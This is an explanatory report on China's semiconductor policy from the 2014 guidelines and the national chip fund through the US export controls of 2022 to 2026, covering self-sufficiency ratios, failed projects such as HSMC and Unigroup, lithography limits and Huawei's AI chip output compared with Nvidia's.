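The megaprojects of 2006 paid Chinese companies and institutes to develop chipmaking technology, but the factories still needed funding. A new factory could cost billions of dollars, earned nothing for years and soon needed newer equipment to stay competitive. China's electronics makers bought most of their chips from abroad. China spent $232.2 billion on imported chips in 2013, more than on imported oil, according to China Daily's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014), though many of those chips were re-exported inside phones and computers.

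### The 2014 guidelines and the turn to equity

In June 2014 the government published guidelines for the chip industry, MIIT's *国家集成电路产业发展推进纲要*. They begin with the industry's weaknesses, and the first is that chipmakers found it hard to raise money. Another is that companies were developing products without regard to what the market wanted, which had been Huajing's trouble in the 1990s. The guidelines set these goals:

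| By | Main goals |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Industry sales above 350 billion yuan; 32/28 nm chips in volume production |
| 2020 | Sales growth above 20% a year; 16/14 nm chips in volume production; Chinese equipment and materials on sale to foreign chipmakers |
| 2030 | Main parts of the industry at an advanced international level, with some firms in the world's first tier |

There is no target for the share of its chips that China should make itself.

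The main new instrument was a national fund that would buy shares in chip companies. A research grant typically ends once a prototype works. A bank loan can pay for a factory, but interest is due before the factory sells anything, and the debt remains if chip prices collapse. A company never has to repay money it raises by issuing shares, and having that money helps it borrow more. High risks and low short-term returns put private investors off chipmaking, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020).

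Officials also hoped that a fund would allocate money better than they had. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), which draws on hundreds of Chinese-language documents, found that policymakers had begun to recognise the waste and corruption in ordinary subsidies. Policymakers expected professional managers with money at stake to be more careful.

Other governments have also subsidised chip factories. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, explain that policymakers hope to win a lasting first-mover advantage, and that some hope to create another Silicon Valley, where companies benefit from being near one another. China was too far behind in 2014 to be a first mover in most kinds of chip, but it could hope to build a similar cluster of chip companies.

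### How a guidance fund works

A ministry, province or city starts a guidance fund by setting a fundraising target and putting in some money from its budget. Most funds aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of the total from other investors. Officials call this money "social capital", a term that also includes investment from state-owned companies and state banks, so a fund can meet its target without any private money.

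Most funds are limited partnerships. The general partner chooses the investments and runs the fund, while the limited partners supply money and share the profits or losses. The general partner may be an independent investment firm, a state-owned one or a body the government created for this role. Officials often keep some influence over investments. Luong and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by the research firm Zero2IPO in which government finance or state-asset departments made the final investment decisions at 29 percent of funds.

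The fund then buys shares in companies, usually minority stakes, or invests in smaller funds that do so. When a company issues new shares to the fund, it receives cash that it can spend on a factory, but when the fund buys existing shares from another investor, the cash goes to that investor.

After some years the fund tries to sell its stake in a company. It can sell on the stock market once the company has listed, to another company in a takeover, or back to the company or its owners.

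Suppose a 10-billion-yuan fund has 2.5 billion from the government and 7.5 billion from other investors, and its investments lose 2 billion. If everyone shares the loss in proportion, the government loses 0.5 billion and the other investors lose 1.5 billion. If the government has instead promised to cover the other investors' losses, as some sponsors do, it loses the whole 2 billion. The other investors get all their money back, so they have little reason to care what the fund buys.

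State-owned investors may have little reason to care about losses even without such a promise. Luong and colleagues quote a former senior official who said that managers at state companies preferred guidance funds because they could blame losses on government policy, whereas they would have to answer for losses in a purely commercial fund.

Local governments adopted the model quickly. The economist Lan Xiaohuan, in The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*, links its spread to the heavy debts local governments had built up under the older way of financing development. By early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, of which they had raised 4.76 trillion. Many provinces and cities targeted the same few industries. When the National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital funds in 2018, one in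 six had never made an outside investment.

### The Big Fund's first two phases

The national chip fund, or Big Fund, began in September 2014 as a company rather than a partnership. Xu and Wang (2019), two analysts at the broker GF Securities, put its first phase at 138.7 billion yuan, above the planned 120 billion, in their review *国家集成电路产业基金二期成立，回顾大基金一期投资方向*. Sino IC Capital was the only manager, and the state-owned China Development Bank held the fund's assets as custodian.

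Most of the Big Fund's money came from the state. The Ministry of Finance held about 26 percent, the development bank's investment arm 23 percent, and the state tobacco monopoly 14 percent, or roughly 20 billion yuan. One Chinese commentator wrote that no private capital took part. However, Xu and Wang list two venture investors, Summitview Capital and Cybernaut, among the later shareholders, so there may have been a very small private share.

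These are some of the largest investments, added up from Xu and Wang's lists:

| Company | Business | Phase one money (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC and its subsidiaries | Foundry | About 22 |
| Hua Hong group | Foundry | About 18 |
| YMTC | Flash memory | 18.9, jointly with Tsinghua Unigroup |
| Tsinghua Unigroup | Chip design and acquisitions | 10 |
| Sanan Optoelectronics | LEDs and specialised chips | About 9 |

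The fund concentrated on manufacturing, in line with the guidelines. Of the 110.6 billion yuan that Xu and Wang could trace, 47 percent went to chip factories and only 2 percent to the companies that make equipment for them. Not all of the money paid for new capacity, since the fund spent 4.8 billion yuan of its Sanan investment on existing shares from the company's largest shareholder.

Xu and Wang's incomplete list covers twelve of the fund's stakes in publicly traded companies. These stakes cost about 22.9 billion yuan and had a market value of about 31.6 billion by October 2019, a paper gain of 38 percent. The equipment maker NAURA's share price had nearly quadrupled, while the stake in Sanan, the largest of the twelve, was down 27 percent. The list excludes unlisted factories, which had received much of the fund's money and had the slowest and least certain returns.

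The second phase started on 22 October 2019 with 204 billion yuan and 27 founding shareholders, many of them provincial and city investment companies. Huanqiu's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点* describes the second phase's role as investing in essential equipment and parts. Early on, the fund still invested in large factories, committing $1.5 billion in 2020 to SMIC's most advanced plant, in Shanghai, and about $1.2 billion to a new SMIC plant in Beijing. A third phase followed in 2024.

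Huanqiu also reports that the first phase "levered" more than 500 billion yuan from local funds and private equity. That figure does not show how much of the investment the Big Fund caused, since many local governments were eager to invest in chips anyway.

### Made in China 2025 and the 13th plan

On 8 May 2015 the State Council issued *Made in China 2025*, a ten-year programme for manufacturing as a whole. It covers ten sectors, including aircraft, ships, medicines, robots and electric vehicles. Chips fall under the first sector, new-generation information technology.

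The programme is separate from the five-year plans but is carried out through them. The 13th plan, which the NPC approved in March 2016, included instructions for officials to implement the programme, and ministries wrote sector plans that overlapped with it. One was the State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016), which set numerical goals for several industries and listed the responsible ministries in an appendix.

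Foreign companies and governments saw Made in China 2025 as a plan to replace imports. According to The Wire China, the European Chamber of Commerce in China warned of this in 2017, and the 2018 report that the US government used to justify tariffs on China mentioned the programme 116 times. Beijing then played down the slogan, but Caixin Global noted in 2020 that the goals had not changed.

The Wire China article argues that self-sufficiency was not a primary goal of the original programme, and that planners turned to it under foreign pressure. Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, writes that the programme made self-sufficiency in chips a national priority. The programme's text partly supports both views. It describes foreign control of key parts and technologies as a problem and sets goals for reducing this dependence, but none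 for making all or most of China's chips at home.

#### What the 40 and 70 percent goals covered

The State Council wanted China to have "independent assurance" of 40 percent of its core basic components and key basic materials by 2020, and 70 percent by 2025. These are two of what officials call the "four basics" of industry. MIIT's *工业和信息化部关于加快推进工业强基的指导意见* (2014) defines the other two as advanced basic processes and the underlying technical services for industry. The components include electronic parts, so some chips probably count toward the goals. Components and materials for trains, power stations and household appliances also count.

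Many writers nevertheless quote 70 percent as the goal for chips alone. In *China to fall far short of IC self-sufficiency goal by 2025*, a news story for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Shen compares a forecast that China would make 19.4 percent of its chips in 2025 with a "Made in China 2025" goal of 70 percent.

In its October 2015 technical roadmap, *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术创新绿皮书* (often called the Green Book), the National Manufacturing Strategy Advisory Committee expected local output to meet 41 percent of Chinese demand for chips in 2015, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030. These figures are in the roadmap's section on demand, while its section on goals for chips mostly repeats the 2014 guidelines. The committee also expected Chinese-made mobile phone chips to make up 35 percent of the domestic market by 2020 and 40 percent by 2025.

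The roadmap is also a source of the market-share targets for other products that foreign governments often attribute to the programme. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, lists targets of 70 percent for industrial robots and 80 percent for high-performance computers, and both match the roadmap. The committee described the roadmap as a reference for companies, investors and officials, and planned to revise it every two years. But a province deciding what to subsidise could easily have treated its targets as mandatory.

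### How self-sufficient was China?

The usual self-sufficiency ratio divides the value of chips made in China by the value of chips bought there. The research firm IC Insights calculated both values. The table takes the firm's 2020 figures from Semiconductor Digest and its 2021 figures from another DIGITIMES story by Shen.

| Billion US dollars | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought in China | 143.4 | 186.5 |
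| Chips made in China by any company | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Chips made in China by companies based there | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Ratio, all factories | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Ratio, Chinese companies only | 5.8% | 6.6% |

Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC made more than 60 percent of the chips produced in China in both years. Leaving them out cuts the ratio by nearly two thirds.

Counting every factory in China is better for assessing jobs, exports or the trade balance, because a Samsung plant in Xi'an also employs Chinese workers and replaces imports. Counting only Chinese companies better measures China's exposure to foreign governments cutting off supplies, though it still understates that exposure because those companies relied on foreign equipment. Self-reliance is mainly about reducing this exposure, and by this measure Chinese companies were supplying about one-seventeenth of China's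 market after six years of the Big Fund.

The ratio also rose little after the fund began investing. For all factories, it rose from 10.2 percent in 2010 to 15.1 percent in 2014, when the fund made its first few investments, and then only to 15.7 percent in 2019, according to Shen's *China to fall far short of IC self-sufficiency goal*. One reason is that factories take years to build and fill, so much of the first phase's money had yet to produce chips. Another is that the market kept growing. In 2021 the value of chips made in China rose by 37 percent, but purchases rose by 30 percent, so the ratio gained less than one percentage point. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) forecast production of $33.6 billion and a market of $183 billion in 2025, a ratio of 18.4 percent.

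Both ratios may still understate what China achieved. "Chips bought in China" includes chips that factories put into phones and computers for export. If half of the chips bought in 2020 had left the country this way, and all locally made chips had stayed in China, the first ratio would have been about 32 percent. Both ratios also classify chips by where they are made. Huawei's design company, HiSilicon, designed some of the world's most advanced phone chips in these years, but TSMC made them in Taiwan, so they counted as imports.

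China met or nearly met the sales targets that the government set in 2014, though it would have fallen far short of a 70 percent goal for chips on either ratio. Industry sales reached 361 billion yuan in 2015, just above the goal, and about 885 billion in 2020. Growth over those five years averaged 19.6 percent a year, just under the 20 percent target. These totals add the sales of designers, factories and packaging firms, so they count some chips more than once and cannot replace the self-sufficiency ratio.

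China had mixed results in meeting its goals for process nodes. SMIC began selling 28 nm chips only in late 2015, in such small numbers that it hardly counted as volume production. It started volume production at 14 nm in late 2019, in time for the 2020 goal, but output was again small. TSMC had reached the equivalent node in 2015 and was making 5 nm chips by 2020.

The Green Book's forecast of 49 percent for 2020 is harder to judge because the committee must have measured output differently from IC Insights. Its starting figure of 41 percent for 2015 is nearly three times IC Insights' figure for 2014.

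### Hongxin, Unigroup and the fund's own managers

The best-known failure of these years was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), in which the Big Fund was not involved. HSMC started in November 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan on factories for 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. Its private founders had no record in chipmaking. Their company held 90 percent of the shares but paid in none of the 1.8 billion yuan of capital it had promised. A company owned by a district government in Wuhan held the other 10 percent and paid in its 200 million yuan.

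The project looked serious for a while because HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and bought an advanced lithography machine, which prints the circuit patterns on a wafer, from the Dutch company ASML. HSMC held a welcome ceremony when the machine arrived in December 2019, and within weeks pledged it to a local bank as security for a loan of about 580 million yuan. By July 2020 the district government had admitted to a large funding gap. It took the company over that November and dismissed the staff in early 2021, without HSMC ever having sold a chip.

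The project failed because the local government badly wanted a chip factory and did not check who was offering to build it. Similar projects failed in several other cities. In October 2020, an NDRC spokeswoman complained that companies with no experience, technology or skilled staff were rushing into the chip industry, and said that officials who backed such projects would be held responsible.

Tsinghua Unigroup made real products, but it failed because of debt. Tsinghua University's holding company owned 51 percent, and a firm run by the chairman, Zhao Weiguo, owned the rest. Zhao wanted to make Unigroup an industry leader by buying other companies. Unigroup acquired two Chinese designers of phone chips, Spreadtrum and RDA, and in 2015 offered $23 billion for Micron, the American memory maker. Micron rejected the bid, and Unigroup later dropped a plan to buy part of Western Digital when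 American officials decided to review it. Unigroup then began building memory factories in China.

Unigroup paid for much of this with borrowed money. Lenders were willing partly because they assumed the state would support a company tied to Tsinghua. By mid-2020 its liabilities had reached about 200 billion yuan. Much of the debt was due soon, but the factories needed years to make a profit. In November 2020 Unigroup defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond, and other defaults followed. A court began its reorganisation in 2021, and a group of mainly state-backed investors took control in 2022. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

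The Big Fund put 10 billion yuan into Unigroup in February 2015 to support its acquisitions. Five months earlier, a Unigroup subsidiary had become one of the fund's eight founding shareholders. This was not necessarily improper, but it was odd for a fund that was supposed to choose companies on their merits.

In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former head of Sino IC Capital. It soon named several of their colleagues. The first announcements gave no details beyond the standard phrase about serious violations of discipline and law. The planners had turned to funds partly to escape the corruption of older subsidies, but the fund's design also created opportunities for corruption. It put even larger sums in the hands of a few managers, who decided which companies would receive billions of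 yuan and knew about purchases that could move share prices.

### Memory chips and the case for risky bets

The most impressive success, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), is also in Wuhan. It makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers when the power is off. Unigroup, the Big Fund and investors from Hubei province set it up in 2016. They built it around XMC, a local factory that had made flash chips for years, so unlike HSMC, YMTC started with engineers who knew the product.

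Flash also suited a latecomer because makers of modern flash increase its capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so they depend less on printing ever finer patterns than processor makers do. YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, then bonds the two together, so it can improve each separately. YMTC began mass production of 64-layer chips in 2019, about two years after Samsung. In April 2020 it announced a 128-layer chip, less than a year after SK Hynix announced its own.

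A second memory company, CXMT, started selling DRAM in 2019 with backing from the city of Hefei. By December 2025 it had grown enough to apply for a listing in Shanghai, with its prospectus *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025). In packaging, the Big Fund helped JCET buy a larger Singaporean rival, STATS ChipPAC. Xu and Wang report that STATS ChipPAC got more than 45 percent of its revenue from advanced packaging and 70 percent from American customers, so JCET gained both the technology and access to the American market.

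Defenders of the policy can argue that a portfolio of risky bets should contain failures. Venture capitalists expect to lose money on many investments and make far more on a few. If every company the Big Fund chose had survived, the fund would probably have been choosing companies that private investors would have backed anyway. Luong and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that guidance funds do best when their sponsors tolerate some risk and leave decisions to professionals.

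The argument is strongest for investments like YMTC, where capable people tried something difficult that might have failed. It does not excuse corruption, or HSMC, where a simple check of whether the founders had paid in their capital would have exposed the problem. Unigroup falls in between, because Zhao's borrowing ruined the group but also helped create YMTC, which kept operating through the bankruptcy.

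The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission regards China's rise as a threat, but *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a chapter of its annual report to Congress, credits China's planning, money and willingness to adapt with overcoming earlier failures. It argues that these let China build an "industrial commons", a pool of suppliers, skills and infrastructure that any Chinese firm can draw on. On this view, a bankrupt chipmaker still leaves behind engineers and suppliers that the next one can use. Rhodium Group's *Was MIC25 Successful?* (2025), an American research firm's evaluation of all of Made in China 2025, is more cautious. It finds that Chinese companies had narrowed the technology gap, but in most of the programme's sectors they still trailed foreign rivals in global revenue, market share and the most advanced technologies.

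A venture fund can justify its failures by showing its total return, but nobody has published a total return for China's chip investments. It would have to include the Big Fund's unlisted factories, thousands of local subsidies, and the money that cities such as Wuhan lost on projects the central government did not back.

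## Chips under export controls, 2018 to December 2026

The chip funds gave Chinese companies money to make chips but did little to make other Chinese companies want to buy them. Phone and server makers preferred foreign chips, which were better and easy to order. From 2018 the United States restricted those orders, first for individual companies and then for the whole country.

### ZTE, Huawei and the 14th plan

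In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies for seven years from selling to ZTE, a partly state-owned maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had admitted shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea, then misled officials about punishing the staff responsible. Its phones and base stations needed American chips, so it halted its main operations just over three weeks after the ban. It reopened in July after paying a $1 billion fine, putting another $400 million in escrow and replacing its board.

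In May 2019 the department added Huawei to its Entity List, a register of organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) describes 2019 as the year when many Chinese technology companies first understood that a chip or an operating system could suddenly become a barrier they could not get past. China's planners had already worried about this for decades.

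At first, Huawei could keep using chips that it designed and TSMC made in Taiwan, because they contained little American content. In May 2020 the department began requiring a licence for chips made to Huawei's designs anywhere in the world if the factory used American equipment or software, as practically every advanced factory does. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. In December 2020 the department also put SMIC on the Entity List and all but barred it from buying equipment used only to make chips at 10 nm and below.

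The Central Committee adopted its Proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan about six weeks after TSMC's last shipment to Huawei. The Proposal called self-reliance in science and technology the "strategic support" for national development. The Outline of March 2021 listed chips among seven frontier fields and called for work on design software, key equipment and high-purity materials. This was a change of emphasis, since the Big Fund's first phase had put only 2 percent of its traceable money into equipment makers. In August 2020, the State Council had already offered a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax to long-lived factories making chips at 28 nm or finer.

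Triolo argues in the DigiChina forum that the 14th plan still treated chips as part of ordinary modernisation because it predates the broad American controls that began in 2022. The restrictions on Huawei and SMIC had changed the priorities in 2021, but officials could still hope that most Chinese companies would keep their foreign suppliers. He finds the 15th plan much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks.

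### Why advanced chips are hard to make without EUV

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers describe the limit with a simple formula:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k reflects how well the factory runs the process; k cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a good result.

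The best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print a half-pitch of about 43 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, so they can print a half-pitch of about 12 nm at the same k. Process node names no longer match any one dimension on the chip. The finest wires on a typical 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart, a half-pitch of 20 nm, so a DUV machine cannot print them in a single exposure.

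Only ASML sells EUV machines. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019, and no EUV machine has reached a Chinese chipmaker since. ASML could still sell DUV machines to China.

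#### Repeated patterning

A factory can get finer lines from a DUV machine by printing the pattern in parts. It prints every second line, etches those into the wafer, then shifts the pattern and prints the lines in between. Two passes halve the distance between lines from about 86 nm to 43 nm, roughly the spacing of the wires on a 7 nm chip. The wires on a 5 nm chip are about 30 nm apart and need more passes. In a variant, factories coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place.

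Each pass adds work and another chance of error. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres off, some wires touch and others sit too far apart. Suppose a wafer holds 100 chips with ten very fine layers each, and each layer takes one pass on an EUV machine or four on a DUV machine. Suppose also that an EUV pass costs $200, a DUV pass $100, and the rest of the work $6,000 a wafer, and that every pass ruins 1 percent of the remaining good chips.

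| | EUV | DUV, four passes a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10 | 40 |
| Cost of the wafer | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Good chips out of 100 | 90 | 67 |
| Cost per good chip | $89 | $149 |

The DUV chip costs about two thirds more, even though each pass is half the price. The factory also gets fewer wafers from each machine, because every wafer goes through it more times.

Manufacturing flaws ruin a larger share of large chips, because a single flaw can spoil a whole chip. In a study of Huawei's chip plans, the research group Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of the 137 mm² processors for Huawei's phones were usable, the same density of flaws would leave only 12 percent of 800 mm² AI processors usable. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 had two pieces of silicon of about 665 mm² each, and its successor has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI estimates that this change alone would raise the share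 of usable pieces from about 18 to 35 percent, and thinks this is why Huawei accepted less silicon per chip.

### The controls of October 2022 and what followed

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended American export controls from named companies to China as a whole. It required licences for the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted equipment for factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM at 18 nm and below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers, and barred Americans from helping such factories. YMTC had announced a 128-layer chip two years earlier, so the flash limit covered its newest product.

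Nvidia responded by designing chips just inside the limits. The controls applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, BIS removed connection speed from the criteria, and Nvidia produced a weaker chip, the H20. The same revision covered more types of chipmaking equipment and applied the equipment rules to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Japan and the Netherlands also adopted equipment controls in 2023.

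China responded in May 2023 by barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, and that summer it began to require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In August Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made on DUV machines. This was about five years after TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018, but many people in Washington had not expected SMIC to make such chips in quantity.

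Huawei also got around the controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Chinese firms also stocked up on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. They bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before an American ban on HBM sales took effect. They had time to do this because the ban was rumoured long before it was imposed.

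#### The third phase of the Big Fund

The state registered the Big Fund's third phase on 24 May 2024, according to *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an anonymous website on Chinese AI chips that cites Reuters. Its capital is 344 billion yuan, slightly more than that of the first two phases combined. The Ministry of Finance is again the largest shareholder, with about 17 percent, but six big state-owned banks that held no shares in the earlier phases put in 114 billion yuan, a third of the total. The third phase is meant to last 15 years instead of ten, which suits equipment and materials companies that may need a decade to develop a product.

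The government also changed how the fund was managed. Sino IC Capital alone chose the investments in the earlier phases, and several of its managers came under investigation for corruption. By the end of 2024, the third phase had set up two large partnerships, one of about 93 billion yuan managed by Sino IC Capital and another of about 71 billion yuan managed by a branch of the State Development and Investment Corporation, a central state-owned company. Having a second manager makes it harder for one small group to control the money, although both managers answer to the state.

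#### American policy loosens and tightens again

American policy changed direction several times after that. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had stopped sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia sold none there in the quarter to July 2025, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes. The administration then let sales resume. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation that China would not otherwise restart shipments of materials the United States needed. China had gained leverage by tightening its own export controls on rare earths that spring.

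In January 2026, BIS loosened the controls further. It began reviewing licence applications for chips such as the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include third-party testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply.

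Later that year the United States turned its attention to two ways a Chinese company could use chips without having them shipped to China. The company could buy chips through a subsidiary in another country or rent time on chips that a foreign company owned.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is. BIS first imposed this requirement in November 2023, and the Diffusion Rule later moved it to another part of the regulations. When the administration stopped enforcing that rule, exporters could argue that the requirement had lapsed with it. Quartz (2026) reports concern that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have bought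 Nvidia's Blackwell chips in this period. The guidance let data centres keep running the chips they already had.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, while companies that train leading models use tens of thousands. The rule adds linked data centres together, so operators can't stay under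 the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned buyers, and formally withdraws most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments. As of December 2026, its effect is unclear because the deadline has not passed and BIS is taking public comments until January.

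### The chip industry in late 2026

#### Design and design software

China's chip designers can design more advanced chips than the factories available to them can make. Huawei leads in AI chips, and Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own. None of these companies can freely send its best designs to TSMC. American rules treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as a controlled AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves factories fewer ways to show this.

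Designers lay out and test chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The United States restricted these companies' sales to China for several weeks in 2025. Chinese EDA companies have working tools, but in Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, the head of a Beijing research institute, still counts EDA among the weak points of China's chip industry.

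#### Manufacturing

SMIC's factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, a third more than a year earlier. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) reports from the company's filings that SMIC ranked second in the world by 2025 sales among companies that only make chips for others.

Most of what SMIC makes is not advanced. 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) attributes 41 percent of its wafer revenue to consumer electronics, 19 percent to industry and cars and only 14 percent to smartphones. SMIC earned about $1,008 on average per eight-inch-equivalent wafer. Even much of the demand from the AI boom was for simpler parts. Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, named power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers.

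SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia's Rubin chips use, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense through 2030. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent, and Epoch AI doubts that SMIC will get past the equivalent of 5 nm this decade without EUV. More passes on DUV machines could increase density further, at still higher cost.

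#### Memory

YMTC is strong in flash memory, and its method of bonding wafers may help in other products. CXMT makes ordinary DRAM in large volumes. HBM is much harder to make, and China's is about two generations behind the leaders'. CXMT assigned only 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses forecasts of 30,000 a month for the end of 2026 and 100,000 for 2028.

Huawei's products in 2026 reflect this shortage. The Ascend 950PR apparently uses slower memory of a kind that CXMT can already supply. It is meant for the stage when a model processes a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation but moves less data. Huawei saves HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

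#### Equipment and materials

China's equipment makers do well in several chipmaking steps other than lithography. In March 2026, NAURA, which sells machines for etching and depositing material, announced one for bonding chips together. Hwatsing makes machines that polish wafers flat. Chinese factories can also import most bonding equipment without an American licence. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in early 2025 to 45 percent at the end of the year.

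Huawei plans to use this opening by stacking two layers of circuits, so that a chip holds more transistors without finer printing. It reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, holds 54 percent more transistors for its size than the previous one. Stacking is much harder for AI processors because they are larger and hotter, and Huawei does not plan to stack them until 2030. Nvidia plans to use stacking in 2028, with chips made on a much finer process.

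Lithography remains the weakest part of China's chip industry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced light but had yet to make a working chip. The government reportedly wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030. Zhang also considers high-end materials a weak point, and says that Chinese alternatives exist in many parts of the industry but perform less well.

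### More chips does not mean better chips

China's chip exports reached $216 billion in the first seven months of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's five-year plan to elevate electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026). The article covers a sector plan that MIIT and the NDRC issued in September.

The export figure measures value, so it can rise with prices even if the number of chips does not. Some of the jump probably comes from higher memory prices, because the AI boom has made memory scarce worldwide. The figure also includes chips made in Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories, and chips that pass through China for packaging. It therefore shows how much chip business takes place in China, but gives little evidence of whether a Chinese company could replace a foreign machine or an Nvidia processor.

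China can therefore dominate the market for older chips and still depend on foreign suppliers for the most advanced ones. A car may contain hundreds of chips that a 28 nm or 40 nm factory can make. The performance of each chip matters more for AI training, because a buyer who substitutes many weak chips for a few strong ones needs more electricity and cables and loses more time moving data between chips.

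### The gap in AI compute

Epoch AI's study compares Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, with Nvidia. It converts each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total theoretical computing speed.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (Ascend 950DT and B300), in thousand trillion operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
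| Memory bandwidth of that chip, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |
| Total output, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei produces about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but their combined computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 use foreign HBM from stockpiles or earlier smuggling, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the other 750,000 use slower memory. The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The smuggling figures are guesses based partly on the revenue of two distributors. But even if Huawei could get ten times as much HBM through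 smuggling as from Chinese suppliers, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

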